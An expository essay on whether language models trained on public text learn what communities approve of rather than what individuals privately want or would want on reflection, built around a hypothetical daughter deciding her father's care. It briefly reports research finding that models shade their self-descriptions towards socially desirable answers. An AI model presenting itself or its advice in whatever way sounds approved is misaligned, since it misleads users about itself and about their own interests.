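# Social desirability and conventional morality in training text versus individuals' considered wishes

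## What people say, what is approved, and what they would want on reflection

Large language models learn most of what they know about human values from text that people wrote for others to read. Writers leave out what would embarrass them and voice opinions that the people around them expect, so a large body of text may be a better record of what a community approves of than of what its members want. Whether models trained on such text represent public approval instead of what individuals would want on reflection depends on both the people and the models.

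Suppose Joan, who is fifty-five, has to decide whether to take her father into her home. He has Parkinson's disease, has fallen twice since the winter, and can no longer manage alone. On Facebook she writes that Dad is moving in, that it will be an adjustment, and that family is family. Her relatives and neighbours hold that a daughter with a spare room should take her father in and not complain. That rule is part of their conventional public morality, the moral claims a community openly approves and expects its members to voice. Privately, Joan wants other people to care for him in a decent nursing home where she could visit on Sundays, but she has told nobody. She is tired, she likes her job, and he was not an easy father.

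Now suppose Joan finds out more. A nurse explains what her father's nights will be like in two years. Joan learns what the nursing home costs, talks to one friend who took her mother in and another who refused, and asks her father, who dreads the spare room as much as she does. After thinking about it for some weeks, she would want him to live in a supported flat ten minutes away, with paid carers at night and herself there most evenings. This is her considered wish, meaning what a person would want for themselves and others after adequate information and reflection. Her neighbours have no rule that recommends it, she never posted it, and she did not want it in March. She may never actually form this wish, since many people in her position have to decide within days.

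### Two gaps

The disclosure gap is the difference between what people write and their private attitudes, meaning what they want or believe now, whether or not they would say so. For Joan, it is the difference between what she wrote on Facebook and her private wish for her father to go into a nursing home. The reflection gap is the difference between people's present private attitudes and their considered wishes. For Joan, it is the difference between wanting the nursing home and wanting the flat. If everyone wrote as frankly as in a diary that nobody would read, the disclosure gap would close, and a model trained on the result would learn that Joan wants her father in a nursing home. She does want that in March, but she would want the flat once she knew more.

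A candid statement can be a worse guide to someone's considered wishes than a public one. As a crude illustration with invented numbers, suppose Joan's post favours spending seven evenings a week looking after her father, her private attitude, as recorded in her diary, favours one, and on reflection she would want five. Taking the post as her considered wish would then be wrong by two evenings, and taking the diary would be wrong by four. The gap between her post and her private attitude is partly cancelled by the gap between her private attitude and her considered wish, because they run in opposite directions. For a man who posts seven, privately wants two and on reflection would want none, the gaps add up, and the diary is the better guide. We therefore cannot infer from the size of the disclosure gap alone how far public text lies from considered wishes.

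A person's private attitudes can include moral ones. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews experiments in which people give up money to do what they think is right, with little or no audience. In one task, participants roll a die under a cup, where nobody else can see it, and the experimenters pay them according to the number they report. The experimenters cannot identify individual liars, but they can compare the reported numbers with what fair dice would produce, and they find that many people report honestly at their own expense. An internalised norm is a social rule that a person has come to want to follow for its own sake. Joan probably has some. Part of her does not want to be the daughter who sent him away, and to that extent her post is sincere.

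The same review gives a reason to be careful with the scale of evenings. In an experiment, the economist John List gave participants $10 and let them give up to $5 of it to a stranger who had $5. About 70% gave something. When List added the option of taking a dollar from the stranger, the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20% took the dollar. What people want, even in private, apparently depends on how the choice is presented, so "what Joan really wants" may be less definite than a number makes it seem.

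### Deceiving others and deceiving oneself

Social desirability bias is the tendency to report what others approve of instead of what one thinks or does. Psychologists found it in personality questionnaires. In 1953, Allen Edwards showed that the more desirable one group of students judged a trait to be, the more likely a second group was to claim it. He later built a 39-item scale from a long clinical questionnaire, the MMPI, using only items for which all ten judges agreed on the desirable answer.

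Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, objected that many items on Edwards's scale described symptoms, such as disturbed sleep or constant worry. A student who denies them may be trying to look good, or may not have them. Edwards's scale correlated at −0.80 with one of the MMPI's clinical scales and at −0.75 with a measure of anxiety, high enough to suggest that it was largely measuring neurotic symptoms. Crowne and Marlowe therefore looked for conduct that the culture approves but that hardly anyone manages all the time. Their 33 true-or-false items include "I have never intensely disliked anyone" and, scored the other way, "I like to gossip at times." Someone who gives the approved answer to every item is claiming to be a very unusual person. On the new scale the two correlations weakened to −0.30 and −0.25. In *This Week's Citation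 Classic* (1983), Crowne explained the underlying idea that people describe themselves favourably to win the approval of others.

That explanation covers only half of the bias. In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984), Delroy Paulhus distinguished impression management, which is favourable self-description aimed at other people, from self-deception, which is favourable self-description that the person believes. He compared answers that students gave anonymously with answers they gave in public, and scores on the scales that best captured impression management rose most in public. The questionnaire he later developed has separate items for each half. Dåderman, Eriksson and colleagues gave a short version to 1,887 Swedish prisoners, nurses, managers and other workers for *Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding* (2026). In that version, "I never regret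 my decisions" counts towards self-deception, while denying that one has ever spoken ill of a friend behind their back counts towards impression management. The two scores had almost no correlation (0.015).

The two halves affect different gaps. Impression management widens the disclosure gap. Joan, for example, knows that she is less glad about the move than her post suggests. If she also wrongly believes that she has endless patience with sick people, the diary will contain that belief too, because it is part of her private attitude. Only better information or harder thinking will change it. Anonymity therefore remedies impression management but does little to correct mistaken beliefs about oneself.

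Researchers still dispute how well the scales measure any of this. Uziel and Schmidt-Barad (2023), in *Impression management in daily life*, cite evidence that people who score high on impression management seem reliable to those who know them, and that tests of actual cheating support this impression. In their own study, 154 students reported on their self-control three times a day for ten days. High scorers reported slightly more self-control in company than alone, while low scorers reported about the same in both. So a person who claims always to obey the law may be lying, or may be law-abiding, particularly when others are around. Crowne and Marlowe made nearly the same objection to Edwards, and it now applies to their successors. Comparing what people say with and without an audience is a more dependable way to find the bias than scoring them on a scale.

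### What people approve and what people do

Approved conduct is also easy to confuse with common conduct. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) calls what most others approve or disapprove of an injunctive norm, and what most others do a descriptive norm. It suggests that people confuse the two because they usually do what they approve of. To test the effect of descriptive norms separately, the researchers left handbills on car windscreens in a hospital garage and observed 139 visitors returning to their cars. When the researchers had covered the floor with litter beforehand, 41% of visitors dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% when they had cleaned it. Among visitors who had just seen a stranger drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor, the figures were 54% and 6%. Disapproval of littering was presumably the same throughout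 the experiment, but visitors littered more when they saw evidence that others had done so.

Suppose most families in Joan's town end up using nursing homes, whatever they say. A model that had learned the approved conduct would predict that her father will move into the spare room, and one that had learned the common conduct would predict a nursing home. Neither would be especially likely to predict the flat.

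### How a model learns from writing

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token the writer actually used. The penalty at each step is −ln *p*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gave to that token. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. This process runs over trillions of tokens.

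Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whatever they thought. If Joan typed "family is family", the model does well by predicting those words, and her wish for a nursing home affects the result only if it leaves some trace in writing. But the training text also includes anonymous forums for exhausted carers, novels about resentful daughters, and memoirs written ten years after the funeral. People describe the same situation differently in each of these, so a model predicts better if it takes into account who is writing and for whom. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to imitate many kinds of writer, some much franker than others, and need not produce a single morality.

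Post-training is later training that shapes a model's conduct with examples, ratings or written principles. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes it as selection among the many characters a model has learned to simulate. Post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. Anthropic's plain-language account, *persona selection model*, gives the example of promoting responses in which the Assistant is knowledgeable and helpful and suppressing ineffective or harmful ones. The idea is a hypothesis, and Marks and colleagues leave open how exhaustive it is. If it is roughly right, the developers' choice of character matters a great deal. A model may be able to imitate Joan on Facebook, Joan in her diary and a social worker who has seen three hundred families through the same decision, and post-training influences which of them the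 real Joan will meet when she asks for advice. The people who rate answers during post-training are also an audience, and may prefer the answer that sounds right.

### What a model represents, what it predicts and what it acts on

A model could have good information about both what people approve of and what they want, and still base its answers only on what they approve of. So it helps to ask separately what a model represents, what it predicts about people, and what it acts on.

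There is strong evidence that models represent what people approve of in at least one country, the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that models estimated everyday norms there better than nearly all individual humans did. Their record across countries is weaker, as described in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026). Both studies concern what people think is appropriate, so a model could score perfectly on such a test without knowing what a particular person privately wants.

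*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows how far models' judgments of what is right can differ from their predictions of what people do. The researchers gave six models, all since superseded, short scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes varied in seriousness (assaults, for example, ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that breaks bones). For each scenario, the researchers asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. On average, the models answered yes to the first and third questions more than 90% of the time, and to the second about half the time. When the witness's best friend had committed a burglary, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting it was right, citing justice, but that people do not report it, citing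 loyalty.

The models evidently had information about the pull of loyalty but made little use of it in their own decisions. That need not be a fault, since hardly anyone wants a model to recommend whatever people commonly do. Reporting a crime also has an unusually clear approved answer, and without a sample of human witnesses the researchers could not check whether "about half" is accurate. For Joan's case, the more important limit is that none of the three questions covers what people privately want or would want on reflection. "Do people report it?" is about common conduct, but someone who keeps quiet about a brother's crime may privately wish for the courage to report it, or may come to wish it after a year of thinking. Models also lean towards the approved answer when they describe themselves. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability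 Biases in Survey Responses*, found that models shift their answers on personality questionnaires towards the desirable end.

People disagree about what models learn and what they should learn. On one view, models learn conventional public morality because people write what is acceptable to say and, under social pressure, state preferences they do not hold (preference falsification). The opposing view is that people also confess, complain and write fiction, which gives models enough evidence to tell what people approve of from what they want. On two other views, considered wishes are the wrong target, so even a perfect forecast of what Joan would want on reflection would not settle how a model ought to advise her. These views differ on four factual questions: how far writing departs from what people privately hold, whether models attribute approved opinions to people who do not hold them,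 whether the bias comes from pretraining text or later training, and whether models can predict where a person's reflection would lead.

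## The view that models learn public morality because text records what may be said

People's habit of writing for an audience would lead a model to treat public morality as what people privately want only if two conditions hold. First, large numbers of people must be able to keep saying something that few of them believe. Second, their writing must contain too little evidence of the pretence for a model to correct for it.

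### How a population keeps up a view that few people hold

The economist Timur Kuran explained how preference falsification on this scale can last. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* (2025) quotes the definitions from his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). A person's private preference is what they would express if nobody pressured them, and their public preference is what they convey to others.

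Kuran had already worked out the mathematics in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), a paper about why revolutions take everyone by surprise. Positions run from 0, full support for the government, to 1, full support for the opposition. A person's private preference *x* is the position they would take in a secret ballot. They choose the public position *y* that gives them the highest value of

*V*(*y* | *x*) = *R*(*y*) + *N*(*y* | *x*)

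Here *R* is the reputational payoff, the rewards and punishments for being known to hold *y*. *N* is the payoff from integrity, which shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. The reputational payoff from joining a side grows with the share of people already on it, since supporters offer each other company, help and a sense of importance. Kuran leaves out the benefit of living under the government one prefers. He assumes that people ignore it when they decide what to say, because one person's voice hardly affects who governs.

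The same calculation applies to Joan, again with invented numbers. When the whole town endorses the rule about taking parents in, she gets 5 points of goodwill for endorsing it too and 1 for openly preferring a nursing home. Saying something she does not believe loses her 3 points of integrity. The 4 extra points of goodwill outweigh that loss, so she posts that family is family. If half the town openly preferred nursing homes, she might get 3 points of goodwill either way, and she would say what she thought.

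Her neighbours may be making the same calculation. Each sees only what the others say, and each one who conforms makes honesty a little harder for the rest. The pretence is stable when people expect as many dissenters as actually speak up, and that number can be zero. In one of Kuran's worked examples, a fifth of the population prefers the opposition without reservation, yet nobody says so because nobody expects others to. If people came to expect more than 15% to speak up, the most discontented would do so, then the slightly less discontented, and so on until everybody publicly backed the opposition, even though nobody's private preferences had changed. Someone who saw only public statements would wrongly infer unanimous loyalty before the shift and unanimous revolt after it.

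Iran is Kuran's most detailed historical example. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure, but he fled sixteen months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. These observers had far better information than newspaper readers. Their surprise is weaker evidence of hidden dissent than it looks, because they would also have been surprised if many Iranians had changed their minds during 1978. And on Kuran's own account, some of those who cheered Khomeini in 1979 were only pretending to support him, so what people said after the revolution is a poor record of what they had thought before it.

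The book extends the theory to communism in Eastern Europe, caste in India and affirmative action in the United States. *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (Rasmusen, 1996) summarises the theory with the example of someone who wants a policy set at 30 on a scale of 100 but would be most popular for saying 70. This person will probably say something in between, so falsification can dilute an opinion without reversing it. Joan's remark that the move "will be an adjustment" may express as much of her private attitude as her relatives would accept.

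Rasmusen also points out some things the theory neglects. People may go along with others because they trust their judgment, as when a party in a Korean restaurant lets one person order for everyone. A daughter who has never nursed anybody may hear everyone with experience say that families should take their parents in, and repeat it because she believes them. Her post would then accurately record her private attitude. Others exaggerate to shift a decision or to stand out, so the people who reject the approved view are sometimes the loudest, even though social pressure usually favours that view.

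### Why more of the same text does not help

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, and 600 of them privately hold an unapproved view, such as that it is fine to put a parent in a nursing home. Each of them writes about it with probability 0.2. The other 400 hold the approved view, and each writes with probability 0.9. On average, they produce 120 statements of the unapproved view and 360 of the approved one, so the view that most people hold makes up 25% of the text.

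A different town, where only 250 people hold the unapproved view and everyone has the same 0.48 probability of writing, also produces 120 statements of the unapproved view and 360 of the approved one. A third town, where 150 people hold the unapproved view and are unusually keen to discuss it, produces the same counts.

| Hold the unapproved view | Chance that each writes | Chance that each of the others writes | Statements for and against | Unapproved share of text |
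|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 120 and 360 | 25% |
| 250 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 120 and 360 | 25% |
| 150 | 0.80 | about 0.42 | 120 and 360 | 25% |

The general relation is easiest to see in odds:

odds in the text = odds in the population × (disclosure rate of the unapproved view ÷ disclosure rate of the approved view)

In the town with 600 holders this is 1/3 = 3/2 × 2/9, and in the town with 250 it is 1/3 = 1/3 × 1. The text supplies only the left-hand side, so there is one equation with two unknowns. Statisticians call such unknowns unidentified, because different values fit the data equally well. Knowing the size of the town narrows the range a little. If nobody writes twice and nobody lies, at least 120 people hold the unapproved view and at least 360 hold the approved one, so the number who hold the unapproved view is between 120 and 640.

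Collecting more statements reduces only the sampling error. With 480 statements, the margin of error on the 25% is about four percentage points, and with 48 million it is about a hundredth of a point. In the town with 600 holders, an analyst who treated the text as an opinion poll would become more certain of the wrong answer as the number of statements grew.

Pretraining would not correct the mistake either. If the penalty for each statement is −ln *p*, a model that gives the unapproved view a probability of 0.25 has an average penalty of about 0.56. A model that gives it 0.6, the true share of people who hold it, averages about 0.81. A model could in principle predict that 25% of posts express the view while also representing that 60% of the town holds it, but nothing in this text would lead it to favour 60% over 25% or 15%.

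The example also understates the distortion, because it assumes that people with the unapproved view only keep quiet. Kuran's theory is about people who state the opposite of what they think. If 240 of the 480 people in the first town who silently hold the unapproved view post the approved one, as Joan did, the text will contain 120 statements of the unapproved view and 600 of the approved view, and the majority's share of the text will drop to a sixth. Approved statements then no longer show that anyone holds the approved view, and the number who privately reject it could be anything from 120 to 1,000.

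The argument applies only to text that doesn't indicate how willing each side was to write. Anyone who knew that holders of the unapproved view were 2/9 as likely to write as the other side could divide 1/3 by 2/9, get odds of 3/2, and recover the 600. Other text, such as anonymous posts by the same sort of people, might supply that information. Some writers also comment on the pretence directly ("nobody round here means it"), but it is unclear whether models make good use of such comments. *Negation Neglect* (2026) concerns models that learn a claim as true from documents that mark it as false, although one participant in the discussion asks whether this has ever happened outside experiments.

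### Wentworth's distinction between values and goodness

Kuran's theory covers people who know what they want and hide it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, drew a broader distinction in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* in November 2025. He suggests that people can find out what they value by imagining things and noticing which ones produce yearning, a feeling he calls "yumminess". His own list includes a great night of dancing, dishes at particular restaurants, and a mathematical theory of the internal structure of minds. Goodness, by contrast, is roughly whatever people tell one another to value. He learned about it from parents, teachers, religious figures, books and films.

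Wentworth thinks these messages spread for several reasons, only some of which have much to do with what people want. Rules against stealing make almost everyone better off. Rules about nose-picking spread because easily disgusted people want everyone else to be less gross. Rules about respecting one's elders may spread because they suit parents and teachers. When the messages conflict with what someone values, the person usually keeps the desire and becomes miserable about it. Wentworth's main example is a gay man in a society that condemns his attraction to men. He is still attracted to men, but he also becomes ashamed or lonely.

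The post does not recommend doing whatever feels good. It describes a man called Albert who rejects goodness altogether and ends up broke, friendless or in prison, because he needed many of its rules to get what he wanted later. Wentworth's *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025) compares rejecting goodness to leaving a religion. Someone can stop treating the Bible as a package and still oppose murder, since most people do not much want to hurt each other and everyone benefits from laws against murder.

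*Human Values ≠ Goodness* is about people. Applying it to training text is a further step, but a tempting one, because if goodness consists of the messages people spread, a very large collection of those messages will contain a great deal of it. A child who hears that good daughters never complain can compare the claim with how she feels. A model has access to a person's feelings only through what that person and people like them have written, so it can't make the comparison Wentworth recommends.

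In *Large Language Models are Evidence Against the Fact Value Distinction*, the blogger apxhard does extend the argument to training text, and welcomes the result. apxhard argues that every sentence in the training data reflects its writer's values, because the writer chose it over other things they could have said. Models have learned "the right way to act" from these sentences, according to apxhard, who cites as evidence that they all seem to settle into being polite, friendly and helpful. But developers select for politeness and helpfulness in post-training, so the agreement between models is weak evidence of what the text contains. Even if the text were responsible, it might have taught models the approved way to act rather than the right one, and an assistant could be polite in either case. apxhard makes a better point that models trained on explicitly stated values should be much more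 tightly bound to modern norms than they are. This suggests that models learn from how people write about everything else as well as from their moral pronouncements.

The researcher known as davidad goes further in *Dialogue* (2026), an exchange about whether sufficiently capable minds tend to discover goodness as a concept. He thinks that recent models have grasped it "rather than merely mirroring human values". On his account, the most efficient way to become capable is to learn almost all human concepts and then correct them by finding more coherent explanations. His opponent answers that no human or machine has discovered such a concept, and that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how they are asked. Davidad's confidence comes largely from a year of talking to models about the subject, and he expects many readers to stop following his argument at that point.

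A model that looks for coherence might detect that the usual arguments for a moral rule are bad, and so avoid repeating public morality where it makes no sense. But coherence can't reveal how many people secretly disagree with the rule, because a town with 600 secret dissenters is just as coherent as a town with 250 open ones. To tell the two towns apart, the model needs information about who keeps quiet. Without it, the model could give very wise answers about daughters and fathers in general and still be wrong about what the daughters in a particular town want.

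### Whether felt desire is a better guide

Wentworth's distinction drew many replies, and several are relevant to whether people's hidden desires are the right thing for a model to learn.

In the discussion under the post, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that Wentworth had left something out. He distinguishes between norms a person has internalised, norms they haven't, and desires they have regardless of any norm. He imagines a twelve-year-old girl who thinks crop tops with giant sweatpants look wonderful, an idea she took from older teenagers and celebrities. When her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue, she rolls her eyes. At night she arranges her pillows in a way she has never mentioned to anyone. Her taste in clothes came from other people, as the lecture on kindness did, but she holds it with enthusiasm and would be insulted to hear that she was only copying.

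Wentworth accepted most of this. He replied that something society taught a person counts as one of their values once it produces the yearning by itself, but not if what they feel is anxiety or a wish to be liked. This is a sensible test for examining one's own mind, but it is hard to apply to a Facebook post. Two women may write "family is family" about their fathers, one because she cannot imagine doing anything else and the other because her aunt will read the post. Agreement with public morality is therefore no evidence of insincerity, and a model that discounted every conventional statement would be wrong about the first woman.

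Another commenter described a value they hold without yearning. They fully endorse helping sick friends as a considered value, but they mostly feel annoyed when they think about buying a sick friend groceries and leaving them on the doorstep. It would be odd to use the word "values" in a way that excludes helping here, as Wentworth could. A model that learned "help your friends when they are ill" from moral stories would represent this person's values better than one that learned from a candid record of their feelings during the errand, which would suggest that they would rather stay at home.

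Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in AI alignment, pressed the point with a more disturbing example. Suppose someone takes great pleasure in torturing animals and has learned only from parents and society that it is wrong. By Wentworth's definitions, torture is among this person's values, and the prohibition is mere goodness, which they should obey only where it serves their own values in the long run. Wentworth replied that the sadist has practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping friends. He added that if practically all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do a lot of it. But a sadist who learned more about what animals feel and thought it over might want to be rid of the desire. The rule they learned from others would then be closer to their considered wishes than the pleasure is.

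Dai also doubted that felt desire is as independent of public morality as Wentworth's contrast suggests. He mentioned communists who yearned for communism so strongly that they endured torture for it, and referred to his earlier essay *Morality is Scary*, which describes people competing for status through displays of virtue and coming to believe sincerely in the morality that results. If that happens often, even a private diary will reflect social pressure, because the pressure has already shaped the person writing it. Dai treats both felt desires and received morality as possible sources of what he really values, and expects to need much more philosophy to decide between them or reconcile them. In the meantime he would rather keep his options open and avoid doing anything that might turn out to be terrible. His post *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), which includes Wentworth's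 argument among its examples, warns against building anything highly consequential on a theory of value that has not had extensive review. Training a model to favour felt desire over public morality would rely on such a theory.

The reply that best separates desires from considered wishes compares two men whose society condemns what they want. One is addicted to heroin and the other is gay. Both feel intense longing and hate themselves for it, so Wentworth's account treats them alike. The commenter thinks the addict is right about what he wants to want and the gay man is mistaken. On reflection, the addict would still wish to be free of the desire, while the gay man would wish to be free of the shame. This difference can't be seen from how strong the longing or the disapproval is.

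Wentworth's remarks about heroin do not resolve this problem. He compares heroin to outside ideas that have become part of what someone yearns for. He says people usually want to prevent this beforehand but afterwards have no particular reason, from their own point of view, to undo it. But many addicts do want to undo it, and try very hard to.

Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase "human values". *Don't use the phrase "human values"* recommends saying whether one means the preferences that people share or the preferences they would have after reflecting. *The ambiguity of human values is a feature not a bug* (2025) defends the vague phrase because it lets people discuss what an AI system should aim at without first settling what that is. The vagueness may well be useful elsewhere, but here it makes it easy to move from the claim that text hides what people want to the claim that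 people would endorse what they want. The second claim needs its own argument.

None of these replies removes the worry about disclosure, but they do show that a hidden attitude can't be assumed to be a considered wish. Even a model that had somehow recovered the 600 would have no information about how many of them would still think a nursing home fine after seeing the place and asking their fathers.

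## The view that text reveals enough for models to tell approval from desire

Posts like Joan's are a small part of what people have written about duty and desire, and optimists think a model trained on all of it can learn to distinguish what people approve of from what they want. Samuel Pepys, for example, kept his diary in shorthand and switched to a mix of foreign languages when he wrote about his affairs. On anonymous forums, people who look after a sick parent admit that they wish it were over. In Tolstoy's *The Death of Ivan Ilyich*, the dead man's colleagues hear the news and think first about who will get his job. Playwrights and preachers have complained about hypocrites for more than two thousand years.

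The main argument for this view is that a model has to tell approval from desire to predict text well. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, points out that people write documents to achieve something, and that a model sees only the words. But the words are evidence about the writer, and a guess about the writer helps the model predict the next word. Suppose a text begins, "Dad moves in on Saturday and everyone keeps telling me how lucky he is." If it appears on Facebook under a photograph of a freshly painted room, the next sentence probably thanks everyone. If it was posted on an anonymous forum at three in the morning, the next sentence is more likely to be something the writer can't say at home.

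Andreas surveyed experiments and concluded that even the error-prone models of 2022 inferred writers' intentions and their more abstract beliefs and goals. He claims only that these systems model intentional communication in a narrow sense.

### Estimating norms and desires together

To understand Joan, a model has to work out how much of her post came from her wishes and how much from the pressure on her. Psychologists have a precise account of how people do this with each other, called inverse planning. The observer starts with a theory of how mental states cause actions, sees an action, and reasons backwards to the mental states. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who walk to a Mexican food truck together. A standard model explains this by their preferences, on the assumption that each wanted to eat several dishes and sharing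 was an efficient way to do it. The same kind of model would infer from Joan's post that she wants her father in the spare room.

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, added a second cause. A desire belongs to one person, while a norm applies to everyone in the same setting. In their littering scenario, Avery is walking down a city street with some crumpled paper and throws it on the ground. Darcy, whom Avery hasn't noticed, sees this and can either ask Avery to pick it up or say nothing. Let *N* stand for whether a norm against littering exists there, *D* for whether Avery wants to throw the paper away, and *A* for whether Avery does. The probability of any combination is

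*P*(*N*, *D*, *A*) = *P*(*N*) × *P*(*D* | *N*) × *P*(*A* | *D*, *N*)

The middle term lets a norm change what people want, as an internalised norm does, and the last term lets it restrain them even when they want to litter. Darcy's desire and action add two more terms of the same form, with the same *N*, so Darcy's action is also evidence about the norm.

In an example with invented numbers, an observer starts out 70% sure that the norm exists. If it does, 30% of people want to litter, and 40% of those people and 5% of the rest actually do. If it doesn't, half of people want to litter, and 90% of those people and 20% of the rest do. Avery's littering therefore has a probability of 15.5% with the norm and 55% without it. After the observer sees Avery litter, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the norm from 70% to 40% and raises the probability that Avery wanted to litter from 36% to 80%.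 Then Darcy objects, which is five times as likely if the norm exists. This raises the probability of the norm to 77% but barely changes the estimate of Avery's desire, which falls to 78%.

To test whether people reason like this, Tan and Ong recruited 200 American adults online. Some participants estimated probabilities, such as how likely someone is to litter if they want to and a norm forbids it. Others saw what Avery and Darcy did, then judged how likely the norm and the desires were. The researchers calculated what the estimates implied and compared the results with those judgments. In the littering scenario, the correlation was 0.934 for the model with both norms and desires, 0.772 with desires alone and 0.461 with norms alone.

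A second scenario, about whether a diner returns a tray, was less conclusive. The full model and the model with desires alone both had a correlation of 0.944, while a version in which norms work only by changing desires did best, at 0.981. Tan and Ong suspect that participants differed too much in how they thought about trays. They also suggest that prohibitions conflict with people's desires more often than obligations do, which makes the effects of norms and desires easier to tell apart. The rule in Joan's town is an obligation, like returning a tray, but it conflicts much more sharply with what she wants. The experiment tested how people explain behaviour but did not check whether their explanations were right.

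Still, a reader of Joan's post needs the two-cause structure. Suppose 40% of daughters in her position privately want their father at home. In a town with no rule about it, 90% of those daughters might post that they are taking him in gladly, as might 10% of the others. A reader of such a post should be 86% confident that its author meant it. In Joan's town, where the rule is strong, the figures might be 95% and 80%, and the same post should raise the reader's confidence only from 40% to 44%. A model that reasoned this way would not mistake approval for desire. But it would need to know that 80% of the reluctant daughters post the approved view, even though their posts look just like everyone else's.

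### What a second source adds

Anonymous text might supply that number. In the town of 1,000 adults, 600 thought it was fine to put a parent in a nursing home, but this unapproved view made up only 25% of the public text. Suppose the town also has an anonymous forum, where each adult has a 20% chance of writing, whatever their view. The forum will contain 120 statements of the unapproved view and 80 of the approved one, so the unapproved view will make up 60% of the text, the same as its share of the town.

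But people with a grievance may be more likely to write in an anonymous forum. If 600 of 1,000 people hold the unapproved view, and they are twice as likely to write there as the others (0.2 against 0.1), the forum will have 120 writers who hold the view and 40 who don't, so 75% of its writers will hold it. Anyone who knew about the factor of two could correct for it by dividing the odds in the forum, 3, by 2, which gives odds of 3/2, or 60%. Anyone who assumed that anonymous people tell the truth, and so applied the 75% to the whole population, would overestimate the number who hold the view by 150.

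Comparing the two sources doesn't reveal the factor. The odds of the unapproved view are 1/3 in public and 3 on the forum, so they are nine times higher on the forum, but many different towns would produce that ratio.

| Willingness to state the unapproved view, relative to the approved one, in public | The same on the forum | Share of the town that holds the unapproved view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 25% |
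| 1/3 | 3 | 50% |
| 2/9 | 2 | 60% |
| 1/9 | 1 | 75% |

Every row fits both sources exactly. The rows range from the first, where the public text is accurate and the forum overrepresents discontented people, to the last, where the forum is accurate and the public text is badly skewed. A third source would not show which row is right, because it would add an unknown bias of its own along with the extra equation.

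So a model needs accurate information, for at least one source, about how willing people on each side are to write there. This depends on who uses the source, how often they write, and whether they write what they think. A forum for exhausted carers attracts mostly people who are struggling, and one bitter son can post forty times. Anonymous forums also have their own audiences and approved opinions, so a carer who enjoys her father's company may not say so among people who have come to complain.

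Some text distinguishes what people approve of from what they want. A memoirist may write that she was lying when she told everyone she was delighted to have her father live with her, which records both what she said and how she felt. Official statistics show how many people went into nursing homes, whatever their families said, but not who wanted it. Novels are less useful than they seem. In "The Death of Ivan Ilyich", Tolstoy is very good on how people conceal what they think, but he invented the colleagues who think about promotions when they hear of Ivan's death, so the story can't show how many real colleagues would do the same.

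A model might not use this information, because it could predict text from Facebook and the forum perfectly well by learning 25% for one and 75% for the other, without representing the 60%. The optimists' best answer is that learning each share separately becomes inefficient as the number of topics grows. With 1,000 moral questions and 50 kinds of source, a model would have to learn 50,000 shares. If each kind of source had its own typical degree of candour, the model would need only 1,050 numbers, one for what people think on each question and one for how each kind of source distorts it. Training therefore puts some pressure on a model to separate people's opinions from their willingness to state them.

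Even this simpler model could not determine the absolute odds for any opinion, because halving the odds for every opinion and doubling every source's figure for candour would leave its predictions unchanged. But one reliable figure, such as the result of a secret ballot on one of the questions, would settle all the others, so the position is much less hopeless than it looked with a single source. The weak point is the assumption that a source is equally candid on every subject, since a man who admits on a forum that he resents his mother may still not mention that he hopes to inherit her house.

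### Asking a model what someone would have wanted

If models can tell wishes from pressure, a natural next step is to ask them directly about the wishes. Oleg Trott proposed something close to this in *Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He would instruct a very good language model, in plain English, to do what a particular person, "having considered this carefully for a while, would have wanted you to do". He specifies the person as they were before superhuman AI existed, presumably so that the AI gains nothing by changing their mind. Trott expects a more capable model to understand the instruction better, and so to follow it better. The instruction refers to the person's considered wish, which in Joan's case would be the flat.

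A commenter first replied that a model fresh from pretraining would instead produce whatever text usually follows such a prompt on the internet. After the heading "Notes From a Prompt Factory" it would write fiction, because only fiction follows that heading today, and a better model would assign fiction a higher probability. Trott asked whether the commenter meant that we can never trust models trained on the internet, since some of it is fabricated. The commenter said no, because pages explaining why there are infinitely many prime numbers are mostly right, while pages offering blueprints for a fusion power plant are wrong or made up, since nobody knows how to build one that works.

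Considered wishes may be more like the blueprints. Plenty of people write that they have decided, after much soul-searching, to take Dad in, and like Joan, they write it for their relatives to read. A model that continued the sentence "Having thought about it carefully, Joan wants" would draw on posts like these, and could present public morality as the result of reflection. Post-training weakens the objection, since it teaches models to carry out instructions instead of continuing documents, and models can now work out things that no web page contains. But a claim about what Joan would want after some weeks of thought is much harder to check than a proof, which a mathematician can check line by line.

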